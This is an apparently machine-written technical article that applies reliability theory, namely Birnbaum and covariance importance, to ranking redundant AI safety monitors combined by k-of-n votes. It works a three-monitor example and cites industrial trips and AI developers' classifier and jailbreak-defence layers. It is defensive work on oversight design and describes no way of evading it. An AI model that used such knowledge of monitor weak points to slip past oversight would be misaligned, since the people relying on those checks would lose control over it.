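# Ranking redundant safety monitors: Birnbaum and covariance importance in k-of-n voting

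## Voting monitors described as a reliability system

A safety monitor checks the behaviour of an AI system and either flags an event as dangerous or lets it pass. It may be a classifier, a second language model, a set of fixed rules or a human reviewer. Every monitor misses some dangerous events, so developers often run several and combine their verdicts using a rule such as the k-of-n vote, which stops an event when at least k of the n monitors flag it.

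Votes of this kind are a standard subject in reliability theory, the branch of applied probability that studies how the failure of parts leads to the failure of a whole system. The theory's importance measures quantify how much each part matters. Birnbaum importance is the probability that a monitor's verdict decides the outcome of the vote. Covariance importance is the covariance between a monitor's success and the success of the vote. Only covariance importance depends on the monitor's own reliability, and the two measures can rank the same monitors in opposite orders.

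The example throughout has three monitors. Monitor 1 detects 70% of dangerous events, monitor 2 detects 80% and monitor 3 detects 90%. The system stops an event when at least two monitors flag it.

### Components and the structure function

Reliability theory treats a system as a set of n components, each of which either works (state 1) or has failed (state 0). Here, monitor i counts as working (x_i = 1) when it flags a dangerous event and as failed (x_i = 0) when it lets one pass. A classifier that runs without a fault and answers on time has therefore still failed if it returns "safe" for a dangerous event. The system works when the vote stops the dangerous event, so a system failure is a missed catastrophe. The model excludes harmless events, so the false alarms they cause need a separate analysis.

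Much of reliability theory concerns lifetimes, such as how long a bearing lasts before it breaks. *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (Hellmich, 2016) separates that problem from the static one, in which each component has a fixed probability of failing when it is needed. Monitors fit the static problem because each dangerous event is a new trial.

The structure function, written φ, gives the state of the system for every combination of component states. With three monitors there are eight combinations, from (0, 0, 0), where all miss, to (1, 1, 1), where all flag. The function is the decision rule in mathematical form. It contains no probabilities, so anyone who knows the rule can write it down without testing the monitors.

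Hellmich calls a system coherent when its structure function meets two conditions:

- The function is monotone, which means that changing a component from failed to working never changes the system from working to failed. A rule that discarded unanimous flags as a sign of a software fault would break this condition, because a third flag could release an event that two flags had stopped.
- No component is irrelevant. A monitor in "shadow mode", whose verdicts go into a log and nowhere else, is irrelevant, since the outcome is the same whatever it returns.

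Coherence matters for ranking because, when monitors miss independently, improving one monitor never makes a coherent system worse, so no monitor can have negative importance.

### The k-of-n vote

*The Reliability of K Out of N Systems* (Boland and Proschan, 1983) defines a k-out-of-n system as one that functions if and only if at least k of its n components function. For monitors, φ = 1 exactly when x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n ≥ k. The rule is coherent for every k from 1 to n.

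With k = 1, one flag stops the event, so the system fails only if every monitor misses it. Engineers call this a parallel system. With k = n, every monitor must flag the event, so one miss causes failure. Engineers call this a series system. In general, the vote misses a dangerous event when at least n − k + 1 monitors miss it, so a 2-of-3 vote fails when at least two monitors miss.

In reliability terms, "parallel" and "series" describe which components must work for the system to succeed, regardless of the order in which they run. Three filters that check a request one after another, each able to block it, are parallel because one working filter is enough, even though they look like a series on a diagram.

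For the 2-of-3 vote the structure function is

φ = x_1·x_2 + x_1·x_3 + x_2·x_3 − 2·x_1·x_2·x_3.

Each of the first three terms equals 1 when both monitors in a particular pair flag. If exactly two monitors flag, one of these terms equals 1 and all the other terms equal 0. If all three flag, the first three terms add up to 3 and the last term subtracts 2, so the total is 1.

A k-of-n vote counts flags regardless of which monitors raised them, so swapping two monitors leaves φ unchanged. If failures are independent, any difference in importance between two monitors must therefore come from their reliabilities. If the rule treated monitors differently, for example by giving one a veto, a monitor's importance would also depend on its position in the system.

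### System reliability and the meaning of independence

The detection reliability p_i is the probability that monitor i flags a dangerous event, and its miss rate is q_i = 1 − p_i. System reliability h is the probability that the vote stops a dangerous event. These probabilities are computed over dangerous events only, so a system with h = 0.9 misses one dangerous event in ten, however rare such events are in the overall traffic.

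h depends on both the individual rates and whether the monitors miss the same events. The usual starting assumption is independence, meaning that knowing one or more monitors missed a dangerous event does not change the probability that the others missed it. The probability of any pattern of flags and misses is then the product of the separate probabilities. This assumption applies only within the class of dangerous events. Over all traffic, the verdicts of useful monitors are correlated because they all flag dangerous events more often than harmless ones, but that correlation is not evidence against independence on dangerous events.

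Engineers also use "independence" in a more physical sense. Guidance on control systems from the British Health and Safety Executive (HSE) describes it as the ability of a system to act alone, without relying on other protective measures or on common utilities. Separate power supplies and cable routes are ways to achieve it. For monitors, the counterparts would be separate training data, base models and inputs. Such separation makes it more plausible that the monitors' misses are statistically independent, but that still has to be tested, because the same event may be hard to detect even for two monitors with nothing in common.

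If the three monitors in the running example are independent, the probability of each of the eight patterns of flags and misses is a product of three numbers. For instance, the probability that monitors 1 and 2 flag and monitor 3 misses is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.056.

| Monitor 1 (0.7) | Monitor 2 (0.8) | Monitor 3 (0.9) | Number of flags | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flags | flags | flags | 3 | 0.504 |
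| misses | flags | flags | 2 | 0.216 |
| flags | misses | flags | 2 | 0.126 |
| flags | flags | misses | 2 | 0.056 |
| misses | misses | flags | 1 | 0.054 |
| misses | flags | misses | 1 | 0.024 |
| flags | misses | misses | 1 | 0.014 |
| misses | misses | misses | 0 | 0.006 |

System reliability, h, is the sum of the probabilities in the rows with at least k flags. For k = 3 only the first row counts, and h = 0.504. For k = 2 the first four rows count, and h = 0.902. For k = 1 every row but the last counts, and h = 0.994. Out of 1,000 dangerous events, the same three monitors would on average miss 496 with k = 3, 98 with k = 2 and 6 with k = 1.

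Hellmich gives the 2-of-3 case as a formula, which is the structure function with each x_i replaced by p_i:

h = p_1·p_2 + p_1·p_3 + p_2·p_3 − 2·p_1·p_2·p_3.

With the example's numbers this is 0.56 + 0.63 + 0.72 − 1.008 = 0.902, as before.

The two-flag rule's detection probability of 0.902 is barely above the 0.9 that monitor 3 achieves alone, so the case for the rule rests largely on its effect on false alarms. Process engineers would not call 0.902 high either. The vote's failure probability of 0.098 is about the same as the one in ten that HSE gives as the typical assumption for a human operator who must act correctly on demand in a well-designed plant.

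The average reliability of the monitors does not determine h either. Three monitors at 0.8 each have the same average as the example, but they give 0.992 for k = 1, 0.896 for k = 2 and 0.512 for k = 3. The unequal monitors in the example do slightly better under the first two rules and slightly worse under the third. Boland and Proschan proved that if all the reliabilities are at least (k − 1)/(n − 1), spreading them further apart within that range while keeping their sum fixed never lowers h. If all are at most that value, spreading them in the same way within that lower range never raises h. For the 2-of-3 vote the threshold is one half, and all three monitors in the example are above it.

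### Where votes and chains occur

Industrial plants use votes among sensors to decide when to shut down. A protective trip compares a measurement, such as pressure, with a set limit and brings the equipment to a safe state when the measurement passes it. HSE names two-out-of-three voting among sensors as an example of redundancy against random hardware faults. This rule limits the harm one bad sensor can do. If one flag were enough to trip, a single faulty sensor could shut the plant down for no reason, and if every sensor had to flag, a single dead sensor could prevent a needed shutdown.

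Nuclear plants choose k separately for each shutdown signal. The *Westinghouse RPS System Description* covers the reactor protection system in plants built by the American manufacturer Westinghouse, and lists the logic for each condition that shuts the reactor down. For high water level in the pressurizer, the vessel that controls coolant pressure, 2 of 3 sensors must detect the condition. High or low pressure there requires 2 of 4. The neutron detectors that monitor a reactor at very low power require only 1 of 2, while one of the turbine signals requires all 4 stop valves to be shut. Two separate trains of electronics each count the sensor signals and open their own circuit breaker. Either breaker alone is enough to drop the control rods, so the trains form a 1-of-2 system on top of the votes.

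AI developers describe their safeguards as layers, and these layers often form a 1-of-n voting system. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several imperfect mechanisms that together make the Claude Fable 5 model hard to misuse. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests, and separate classifiers block the response when they detect a harmful request or output. Either a refusal or a block is enough to prevent the harm, so k = 1. The company also analyses patterns of misuse after the fact, but this analysis comes too late to stop the event being modelled, so it is left out of that event's structure function.

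OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, with refusals by the model, safety classifiers and offline detection. Astra also has a monitor for misaligned behaviour, a system of classifiers that checks the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stops activity that may be unauthorized. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this monitoring covers all external use of Astra in which the model uses tools. OpenAI does not give the rule for combining the monitor's classifiers, so k could be anything from 1 to n.

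The opposite extreme also occurs in AI safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trace the development of Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The 2025 version had one classifier on the user's input and another on the model's output. Either could block, so it was a 1-of-2 system. A later design was a cascade in which a classifier that used little compute screened every exchange and passed the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a more accurate classifier that used more compute. Blocking required a flag from both, so k = n = 2.

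A series system is normally a poor choice for detection, since each stage adds its own misses. Cunningham and colleagues limited the first stage's misses by setting its threshold so low that it flagged the vast majority of known attacks from internal testing. With p_1 close to 1, the product p_1·p_2 is close to p_2, so the system saves computation with little loss of detection. The second stage of their final system combines two classifiers' scores before either score is turned into a yes-or-no verdict, so the binary model does not describe that stage directly.

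In practice, chains and cascades differ from a simultaneous vote in how their detection rates are measured. A later stage in a cascade receives only the events that an earlier stage flagged, and a later filter in a chain may receive only what earlier filters let through. A rate measured on those events is a conditional probability, and multiplying conditional probabilities along the chain gives the correct system reliability without assuming independence. Rates measured on all dangerous events can be multiplied in the same way only if the stages miss independently. Confusing the two kinds of rate can make a system look much better or worse than it is.

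*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a study of language models that judge whether content is safe, considers a vote with k between 1 and n. The ensemble returns "unsafe" when at least half of its judges do, which for three judges is a 2-of-3 vote. The paper analyzes how often the ensemble reverses its verdict on a clear case after a change that should make no difference, assuming that the judges' reversals are independent for any given item. It leaves building such an ensemble to future work.

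### Why rank the monitors

Hellmich describes importance measures as a way to identify a system's weaknesses and its potential for improvement. With monitors, the need usually arises from one of a few decisions. A team may be able to afford to retrain only one monitor and want the largest gain in h. It may have to drop a monitor to save money or time, and must then also decide whether to change k. An auditor may want to know whether a design that looks redundant actually depends on a single monitor. For these decisions, the order of the monitors usually matters more than the exact importance values.

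A monitor's contribution depends on what the others miss, so detection reliability alone is not enough to rank monitors. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) illustrates this with a person and an AI assistant who both look for laboratory hazards, where either can catch one. If the person finds 80% of hazards and the assistant finds 70%, together they find 94%, a gain of 14 percentage points over the person alone. If the person is tired and finds only 50%, the assistant, still finding 70%, brings the pair to 85%, a gain of 35 points. The calculation assumes that the two miss hazards independently and that the person acts on the assistant's warnings. Radpour acknowledges that over-reliance on the AI can undermine both assumptions.

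Radpour's paper is the closest published work on ranking monitors, but it contains no importance measure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also draws on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, but it uses them to identify qualities that a single agent should have, such as repeatable behaviour and predictable failure. A literature search in December 2026 found no paper that applies Birnbaum or covariance importance to AI monitors. This application is therefore new, although the formulas are standard.

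## How to calculate Birnbaum and covariance importance

Both importance measures start by comparing system reliability when monitor i is certain to flag every dangerous event, usually written h(1_i), with system reliability when it is certain to miss every one, h(0_i). The value of k and the other monitors stay the same in both calculations.

In a k-of-n vote, h(1_i) and h(0_i) are each the reliability of a smaller vote among the other n − 1 monitors. Those monitors must supply at least k − 1 flags if monitor i is certain to flag, and at least k if it is certain to miss. In the 2-of-3 vote, h(1_i) is the probability that at least one of the other two monitors flags, and h(0_i) is the probability that both do. For monitor 1, the other two detect 80% and 90% of dangerous events, so h(1_1) = 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.98 and h(0_1) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

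### Splitting system reliability on one monitor

Monitor i flags a dangerous event with probability p_i, and the vote then stops the event with probability h(1_i). It misses with probability q_i, and the vote then stops the event with probability h(0_i). Adding the two cases gives

h = p_i·h(1_i) + q_i·h(0_i).

Reliability textbooks call this step pivotal decomposition. For monitor 1, it gives 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.72 = 0.902, which matches the sum over the eight patterns of flags and misses. The step relies on the monitors being independent, because h(1_i) and h(0_i) use the same detection probabilities for the other monitors.

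Replacing q_i with 1 − p_i and collecting terms gives

h = h(0_i) + p_i·[h(1_i) − h(0_i)].

The difference in brackets is the Birnbaum importance of monitor i, or I^B(i).

| Monitor | p_i | h(1_i) | h(0_i) | Birnbaum importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.38 |

### Three readings of Birnbaum importance

Hellmich writes Birnbaum importance in three ways, which all give the same number when the monitors miss independently. One is the difference just calculated, which is system reliability with a perfect monitor i minus system reliability with a useless one.

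I^B(i) is also the partial derivative of h with respect to p_i, the rate at which h rises as p_i rises and everything else stays fixed. The last equation is a straight line in p_i with slope I^B(i), so multiplying any change in p_i by I^B(i) gives the exact change in h, as long as no other monitor changes. For example, raising p_1 from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.026 to h.

The gains from improving two monitors do not simply add up. Raising monitor 2 from 0.8 to 0.9 on its own would add 0.034 to h, and raising monitor 1 to 0.8 on its own would add 0.026, for a sum of 0.060. Raising both takes h from 0.902 to 0.954, a gain of only 0.052, because raising monitor 1 to 0.8 lowers the slope for monitor 2 from 0.34 to 0.26.

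The remaining reading is the probability that monitor i is pivotal, meaning that exactly k − 1 of the other monitors flag a dangerous event. If at least k of the others flag it, the vote stops the event whatever monitor i does, and if fewer than k − 1 flag it, the event gets through whatever monitor i does. Switching x_i from 0 to 1 therefore raises the structure function φ from 0 to 1 when monitor i is pivotal and changes nothing otherwise. The average change in φ, which is h(1_i) − h(0_i), is thus the probability that monitor i is pivotal.

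In the 2-of-3 vote, a monitor is pivotal when the other two disagree. For monitor 1 this happens with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. Monitor 3 is pivotal most often because monitors 1 and 2 disagree more than any other pair, on 38% of dangerous events.

*Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (Szajowski and Średnicka, 2021) describes a correspondence between reliability systems and the voting games of cooperative game theory, so the comparison with a casting vote is literal. A component corresponds to a player, and a set of components sufficient to make the system work corresponds to a winning coalition. Measuring a component's importance is then the same problem as measuring a player's power.

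### The monitor's own reliability drops out

Neither h(1_i) nor h(0_i) contains p_i, so a monitor's own reliability has no effect on its Birnbaum importance. For monitor 1 in the 2-of-3 vote, the formula is

I^B(1) = p_2 + p_3 − 2·p_2·p_3,

and the formulas for the other two have the same form. If retraining raised monitor 1 from 70% to 80%, its own importance would stay at 0.26. Monitor 2 would fall from 0.34 to 0.26 and monitor 3 from 0.38 to 0.32. The ranking as a whole therefore still depends on every monitor's reliability, as Hellmich points out.

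A team that has not yet measured its monitors can calculate only structural importance, which depends on the voting rule alone. *A variance-based importance index for systems with dependent components* (Arriaza, Navarro and colleagues, 2024) lists it as one of Birnbaum's three classes, alongside reliability importance, the kind calculated here, and lifetime importance. Structural importance treats every pattern of flags and misses as equally likely, as if each monitor detected half of all dangerous events. In a k-of-n vote, every monitor then gets the same value, so structural importance cannot rank the monitors within a vote, but it can compare voting rules. The value is the number of ways to choose k − 1 of the other n − 1 monitors, divided by 2^(n−1). This is 1/2 for the 2-of-3 vote. With five monitors, it is 3/8 for k = 3 but only 1/16 for k = 1 or k = 5.

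### A recursion for larger votes

With three monitors, listing the cases by hand is easy. With n monitors, the other n − 1 have 2^(n−1) patterns of flags and misses, so the list soon becomes too long. Huseby and Dahl, in *Risk- and Reliability Analysis with Applications*, a University of Oslo textbook, give a shorter method that adds components one at a time and keeps track only of how many work. To find the Birnbaum importance of monitor i, apply it to the other monitors:

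1. Leave out monitor i and start with no monitors, so that the number of flags is 0 with probability 1.
2. Add one of the other monitors, with detection reliability p and miss rate q. For each possible number of flags s, calculate new P(s) = old P(s)·q + old P(s − 1)·p.
3. Repeat step 2 until all n − 1 of the others are in.
4. Read off P(k − 1), the probability that exactly k − 1 of them flag.

The formula in step 2 covers the two ways to reach s flags. Either there were already s and the new monitor misses, or there were s − 1 and the new monitor flags. Here is the calculation for monitor 3:

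| Monitors included | P(0 flags) | P(1 flag) | P(2 flags) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitor 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Monitors 1 and 2 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

Since k − 1 = 1, the Birnbaum importance of monitor 3 is the probability that exactly one of the other two monitors flags, which is 0.38. Adding monitor 3 gives system-wide probabilities of 0.006, 0.092, 0.398 and 0.504 for zero, one, two and three flags. The last two add up to the system reliability, h = 0.902, so the same few lines of code can calculate both reliability and importance.

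Huseby and Dahl count (n − 1)(n + 2) multiplications for a whole system. For 20 monitors, that is 418 multiplications, even though there are more than a million possible patterns of flags and misses. Ranking all the monitors means repeating the recursion n times, leaving out a different monitor each time, which is still trivial for a computer.

Huseby and Dahl's example is a 6-of-8 system with component reliabilities of 0.75, 0.80, 0.82, 0.65, 0.88, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.86, and a system reliability of 0.8524. The four steps give a Birnbaum importance of 0.214 for the least reliable component and 0.271 for the most reliable one.

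The number of flags follows a Poisson binomial distribution, the distribution of the number of successes in independent trials with unequal probabilities. *The Poisson binomial distribution* (2019) reviews several exact ways to compute it, including a Fourier transform. Some of the recursions it lists use the odds p/(1 − p), which are undefined for a monitor that never misses (p = 1). Huseby and Dahl's version involves no division, so it also works for such a monitor.

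### Covariance importance

Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. A monitor's success and the vote's success each take only the values 0 and 1, so their product equals 1 only when both succeed. Covariance importance is therefore

I^c(i) = P(monitor i flags and the vote stops the event) − p_i·h.

If a monitor's verdict were independent of the outcome, the joint probability would be p_i·h. For monitor 1, this is 0.7 × 0.902 = 0.6314. The actual probability that monitor 1 flags and the vote stops the event is 0.7 × 0.98 = 0.686. The difference, 0.0546, is monitor 1's covariance importance. Out of 1,000 dangerous events, monitor 1 and the vote both succeed in about 55 more than they would if the two were independent.

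The link to Birnbaum importance takes two steps. The joint probability is p_i·h(1_i), so

I^c(i) = p_i·[h(1_i) − h].

Substituting the pivotal decomposition for h turns the bracket into q_i·[h(1_i) − h(0_i)], which gives the identity

I^c(i) = p_i·q_i·I^B(i).

The bracketed term in the first of these formulas, h(1_i) − h, is itself a measure called risk reduction. Hellmich shows that covariance importance also equals q_i times risk achievement, h − h(0_i).

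The factor p_i·q_i is the variance of the monitor's verdict over dangerous events. Covariance importance multiplies this variance by how often the verdict decides the outcome. If a monitor flags every dangerous event, its verdict has no variance, so its covariance importance is zero even if the vote would often fail without it.

| Monitor | p_i·q_i | Birnbaum importance | Covariance importance | Share of total covariance importance |
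|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.0546 | 38.1% |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.0544 | 38.0% |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.0342 | 23.9% |

The last column shows each value as a percentage of the sum of all three. Hellmich suggests this normalization to make comparison easier. The percentages are not shares of system reliability.

The covariance order is the reverse of the Birnbaum order, but monitors 1 and 2 are almost tied. If monitor 1 detected 69% of dangerous events instead of 70%, monitor 2 would rank above it, with a covariance importance of 0.0557 against 0.0556.

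Hellmich gives shorter formulas for the two extreme voting rules. If every monitor must flag, the vote fails whenever monitor i misses, so h(0_i) = 0 and I^c(i) = q_i·h. If one flag is enough, h(1_i) = 1 and I^c(i) = p_i·(1 − h). For monitor 1, covariance importance is 0.3 × 0.504 = 0.1512 under the first rule and 0.7 × 0.006 = 0.0042 under the second.

### Bounds and the effect of the monitor's own reliability

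Covariance importance in a coherent system always lies between 0 and 1/4, because it is the product of p_i·q_i, which is never more than 1/4, and I^B(i), which is a probability. Hellmich proves that a monitor can reach 1/4 only if it detects exactly half of all dangerous events and the outcome always matches its verdict. For example, a monitor with p = 0.5 reaches 1/4 if it is the only one in the system.

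A value of 0 means that the monitor's verdict and the outcome are statistically independent. This can happen even to a monitor that is part of the vote. If monitors 2 and 3 flagged every dangerous event, their two flags would always be enough, and monitor 1's verdict would never change the outcome. Only an irrelevant monitor, such as one in shadow mode, has zero covariance importance regardless of the monitors' reliabilities.

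With the other monitors fixed, I^B(i) is constant, so covariance importance is proportional to p_i·q_i. It peaks at p_i = 0.5 and falls to zero at p_i = 0 and p_i = 1. Raising p_i from 0.5 to 0.99 cuts p_i·q_i from 0.25 to 0.0099, so covariance importance falls about 25-fold. If monitor 1 improved by this much while monitors 2 and 3 stayed the same, its covariance importance would drop from 0.065 to 0.0026, and system reliability would rise from 0.85 to 0.977.

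A monitor with low covariance importance can therefore be good or poor. The curve is symmetric, so a monitor that detects 1% of dangerous events gets the same value as one that detects 99%, if the other monitors are the same. A reader also needs p_i to tell them apart.

### Reading the measures from logs

A team with a log of verdicts on known dangerous events can estimate both measures by counting. The log must include every monitor's verdict on every event, even on events that the vote missed, which rules out logs from a cascade.

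The Birnbaum importance of monitor i is the fraction of events on which exactly k − 1 of the other monitors flagged. For covariance importance, count the events on which monitor i flagged and the total number of flags was exactly k. These are the events that the vote would have missed without monitor i's flag. If the monitors miss independently, the probability of such an event is p_i·I^B(i), so multiplying it by the miss rate gives covariance importance:

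I^c(i) = q_i·P(monitor i flagged and the count was exactly k).

In the running example, monitor 1 and exactly one other monitor flag in two of the eight patterns. These patterns have probabilities 0.126 and 0.056, which sum to 0.182, and 0.3 × 0.182 = 0.0546. The same calculation gives 0.2 × 0.272 = 0.0544 for monitor 2 and 0.1 × 0.342 = 0.0342 for monitor 3.

Missed events provide a second way to calculate covariance importance. If monitor i missed an event and exactly k − 1 monitors flagged it, a flag from monitor i would have stopped the event. Under independence, covariance importance equals p_i times the probability of this case. For monitor 1, that is 0.7 × 0.078 = 0.0546. If the two methods give clearly different answers on a large log, the monitors are not missing independently.

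The definition of covariance gives a third estimate, which does not assume independence. It is the fraction of events on which monitor i flagged and the vote succeeded, minus the product of monitor i's flag rate and the vote's success rate.

If a production log records only the events that the vote stopped, teams can use it to count the events with exactly k flags, but not to calculate the miss rates or the total number of dangerous events. They are more likely to have complete records from a test set, where they know in advance which events are dangerous.

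### Origins of the two measures

Z. W. Birnbaum introduced his measure in a 1968 report for the US Office of Naval Research, to which Szajowski and Średnicka trace later research on component importance. He defined a component's importance for functioning as the rise in the probability that the system works when we learn that the component works. Its importance for failure is the rise in the probability that the system fails when we learn that the component has failed. Birnbaum importance is the sum of the two. For monitor 1, importance for functioning is 0.98 − 0.902 = 0.078 and importance for failure is 0.902 − 0.72 = 0.182, so its Birnbaum importance is 0.26.

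The 1968 report also contains the covariance identity, but only as an algebraic step in a proof. Birnbaum and Esary (1965) had already given a related formula in *Some Inequalities for Reliability Functions*, for systems whose components all have the same reliability p. Using a result from earlier work, they showed that the covariance between the system's success and the number of working components is p(1 − p) times the derivative of h.

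The version for unequal monitors can be used to check a calculation, because the covariance importances of all the monitors must add up to the covariance between the number of flags and the vote's success. In the running example, the product of the number of flags and the vote's success averages 2.308. The average number of flags is 2.4 and the vote succeeds with probability 0.902, so the covariance is 2.308 − 2.4 × 0.902 = 0.1432. The three importances, 0.0546, 0.0544 and 0.0342, also add up to 0.1432.

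About half a century after Birnbaum's report, Hellmich turned covariance into an importance measure. The idea was that a component matters if its failure is strongly associated with system failure, so a standard measure of statistical dependence should also measure importance.

Hellmich also examined mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much learning a component's state reduces uncertainty about the outcome. In the running example, it is 0.107 bits for monitor 1, 0.117 for monitor 2 and 0.069 for monitor 3. This reverses the order of monitors 1 and 2, which were nearly tied, and leaves monitor 3 last. Hellmich proved that covariance gives high importance to unreliable components in series and reliable components in parallel, even within larger systems. For mutual information, the proof without extra conditions covers only pure series and pure parallel systems, and the general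 case is a conjecture.

Hellmich considers Birnbaum importance the better guide to where to spend money on raising system reliability, because it gives the gain in h for each unit of improvement in a component. Birnbaum also intended this use and proposed dividing each component's importance by the cost of improving it. Covariance importance identifies the components whose failures are most strongly associated with system failure, and Hellmich suggests using it to test whether a safety design is balanced. The paper sets no threshold for balance. A natural reading is that a design is unbalanced if one component's covariance importance is far above the rest, which is not the case for the three monitors here.

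## When a monitor's own reliability changes its rank

In the running example, Birnbaum importance ranks the monitors 3, 2, 1 and covariance importance ranks them 1, 2, 3. The measures differ only by the factor p_i·q_i, which shrinks as a monitor's detection reliability rises above one half. Whether this factor changes the order of two monitors depends on k and the other monitors in the vote. All results here assume that the monitors miss independently.

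### Comparing two monitors

Take two monitors, i and j, with p_i above p_j. Let a be the probability that exactly k − 2 of the remaining n − 2 monitors flag a dangerous event, and let b be the probability that exactly k − 1 do.

For monitor i to be pivotal, either monitor j flags along with k − 2 of the rest, or monitor j misses and k − 1 of the rest flag. The same reasoning applies to monitor j, so

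I^B(i) = p_j·a + q_j·b

I^B(j) = p_i·a + q_i·b.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

I^B(i) − I^B(j) = (p_i − p_j)·(b − a).

Birnbaum importance therefore ranks the more reliable monitor first when b exceeds a, and the less reliable one first when a exceeds b.

If the monitors other than i and j raise k − 2 flags, i and j must both flag to reach k. They then act as a series system, in which the less reliable component matters more. If the others raise k − 1 flags, a flag from either i or j is enough, so the two act as a parallel system, in which the more reliable component matters more. With any other number of flags from the rest, neither i nor j affects the outcome.

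For covariance importance, multiply I^B(i) by p_i·q_i and I^B(j) by p_j·q_j before subtracting. After collecting terms,

I^c(i) − I^c(j) = (p_i − p_j)·(b·q_i·q_j − a·p_i·p_j).

Both products in the last bracket are probabilities of outcomes that can be seen in a log. The first, b·q_i·q_j, is the probability that the vote misses an event by one flag and that both i and j missed it. The second, a·p_i·p_j, is the probability that the vote stops an event with no flag to spare and that both i and j flagged it. Covariance importance ranks the more reliable monitor first only if the first outcome is more common. Good monitors rarely miss together and often flag together, which favours the less reliable monitor.

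Dividing by a·q_i·q_j turns the covariance condition into a comparison of ratios:

b/a > (p_i/q_i)·(p_j/q_j).

The ratio p/q is a monitor's odds of flagging a dangerous event. A monitor that detects 80% of dangerous events has odds of 4, because it flags four for each one it misses.

The two measures thus disagree about a pair when b/a lies between 1 and the product of the two monitors' odds. If p_i + p_j is greater than 1, that product is greater than 1, and whenever the measures disagree, Birnbaum importance ranks the more reliable monitor first and covariance importance ranks it second. If p_i + p_j is less than 1, the product is less than 1 and these rankings are reversed. For monitors that detect 80% and 90%, the measures disagree when b/a is between 1 and 36. For monitors that detect 95% and 99%, the upper limit rises to 1,881.

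In a 2-of-3 vote, choosing a pair leaves one other monitor. Its miss rate is a and its detection reliability is b, so b/a is its odds of detection.

| Pair in the running example | b/a (odds of the third monitor) | Product of the pair's odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 9 | 9.33 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 21 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.33 | 36 |

In every row, b/a falls between 1 and the product, so the two measures disagree about all three pairs and rank the monitors in opposite orders. In the first row, b/a almost equals the product, so monitors 1 and 2 nearly tie in covariance importance.

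### Why the extreme voting rules cause no disagreement

When k = 1, a is zero because the number of flags cannot be −1. If no monitor is perfect or useless, b is positive and both measures rank the more reliable monitor first. When k = n, b is zero because n − 2 monitors cannot raise n − 1 flags, and both measures rank the less reliable monitor first.

The running example shows both cases. With k = 1, the Birnbaum importances of monitors 1, 2 and 3 are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06, and their covariance importances are 0.0042, 0.0048 and 0.0054. With k = 3, the Birnbaum importances are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, and the covariance importances are 0.1512, 0.1008 and 0.0504. The two measures have very different values, but for each k they rank the monitors in the same order.

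Hellmich shows that the result about series and parallel components within larger systems holds for Birnbaum importance too. Suppose three monitors vote 2-of-3 on whether to stop an event, and a person must confirm every decision to stop it. If the person is no more reliable than a given monitor, the person is at least as important as that monitor by both measures.

Arrangements like this one are not k-of-n votes, so the comparison of a and b does not cover them. *Comparing Birnbaum Importance Measure of System Components* (Meng, 2004) gives structural criteria for comparing the components of any coherent system, which are useful when nobody has measured the components' reliabilities.

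### Boland and Proschan's threshold

A computer can easily calculate a and b for every pair, but Boland and Proschan give a condition that often determines the Birnbaum order without this calculation. One lemma in their paper, about the partial derivatives of h, gives the formula for the Birnbaum difference. A second lemma shows that b is at least a if all the remaining n − 2 monitors have detection reliabilities of at least (k − 1)/(n − 1), and at most a if all are at or below that value. This comparison does not depend on the reliabilities of i and j.

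The proof, for k between 2 and n − 1, works by counting patterns:

1. Start with a pattern in which exactly k − 2 of the remaining monitors flag, so n − k of them miss.
2. Change one of those misses to a flag. This multiplies the probability of the pattern by that monitor's odds. A detection reliability of at least (k − 1)/(n − 1) means odds of at least (k − 1)/(n − k).
3. There are n − k misses to change, so the new patterns together have at least k − 1 times the probability of the original one. Over all the starting patterns, the total is at least (k − 1)·a.
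4. This total counts each pattern with k − 1 flags k − 1 times, once for each flag that could have been the changed one. It therefore equals (k − 1)·b, and b is at least a.

If all n monitors have reliabilities above the threshold, the lemma applies to every pair, so Birnbaum importance ranks them from most to least reliable. If all are below it, the ranking is reversed. For a majority vote among an odd number of monitors, the threshold is one half.

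The same counting also limits how large b/a can be. In a majority vote, (n − k)/(k − 1) equals 1, and b/a lies between the lowest and highest odds among the remaining monitors. Let i be the most reliable monitor in a majority vote where every monitor detects more than half of all dangerous events. No other monitor has higher odds than i, so b/a cannot exceed the odds of i. Every other monitor's odds are greater than 1, so b/a is less than the product of i's odds and any other monitor's odds. The most reliable monitor in such a vote therefore always ranks first in Birnbaum importance and last in covariance importance.

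Boland and Proschan were not ranking components. Their theorem concerns the effect on h of spreading reliabilities apart while keeping their sum fixed, and the link to Birnbaum importance is direct. Moving an amount δ of detection reliability from monitor j to the more reliable monitor i changes h by

δ·(b − a)·(p_i − p_j + δ).

Lowering the less reliable monitor's reliability and raising the more reliable monitor's by the same amount increases h exactly when Birnbaum importance ranks the more reliable monitor first. In the running example, lowering monitor 2 from 0.80 to 0.75 and raising monitor 3 from 0.90 to 0.95 increases h from 0.902 to 0.905.

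Their own example is a 3-of-4 system, for which the threshold is 2/3. Components with reliabilities 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give a system reliability of 0.902, compared with 0.900 for components at 0.95, 0.95, 0.75 and 0.75, and 0.890 for four components at 0.85. The first figure matches the running example because a component that never fails supplies one of the three required successes, leaving a 2-of-3 vote among the rest.

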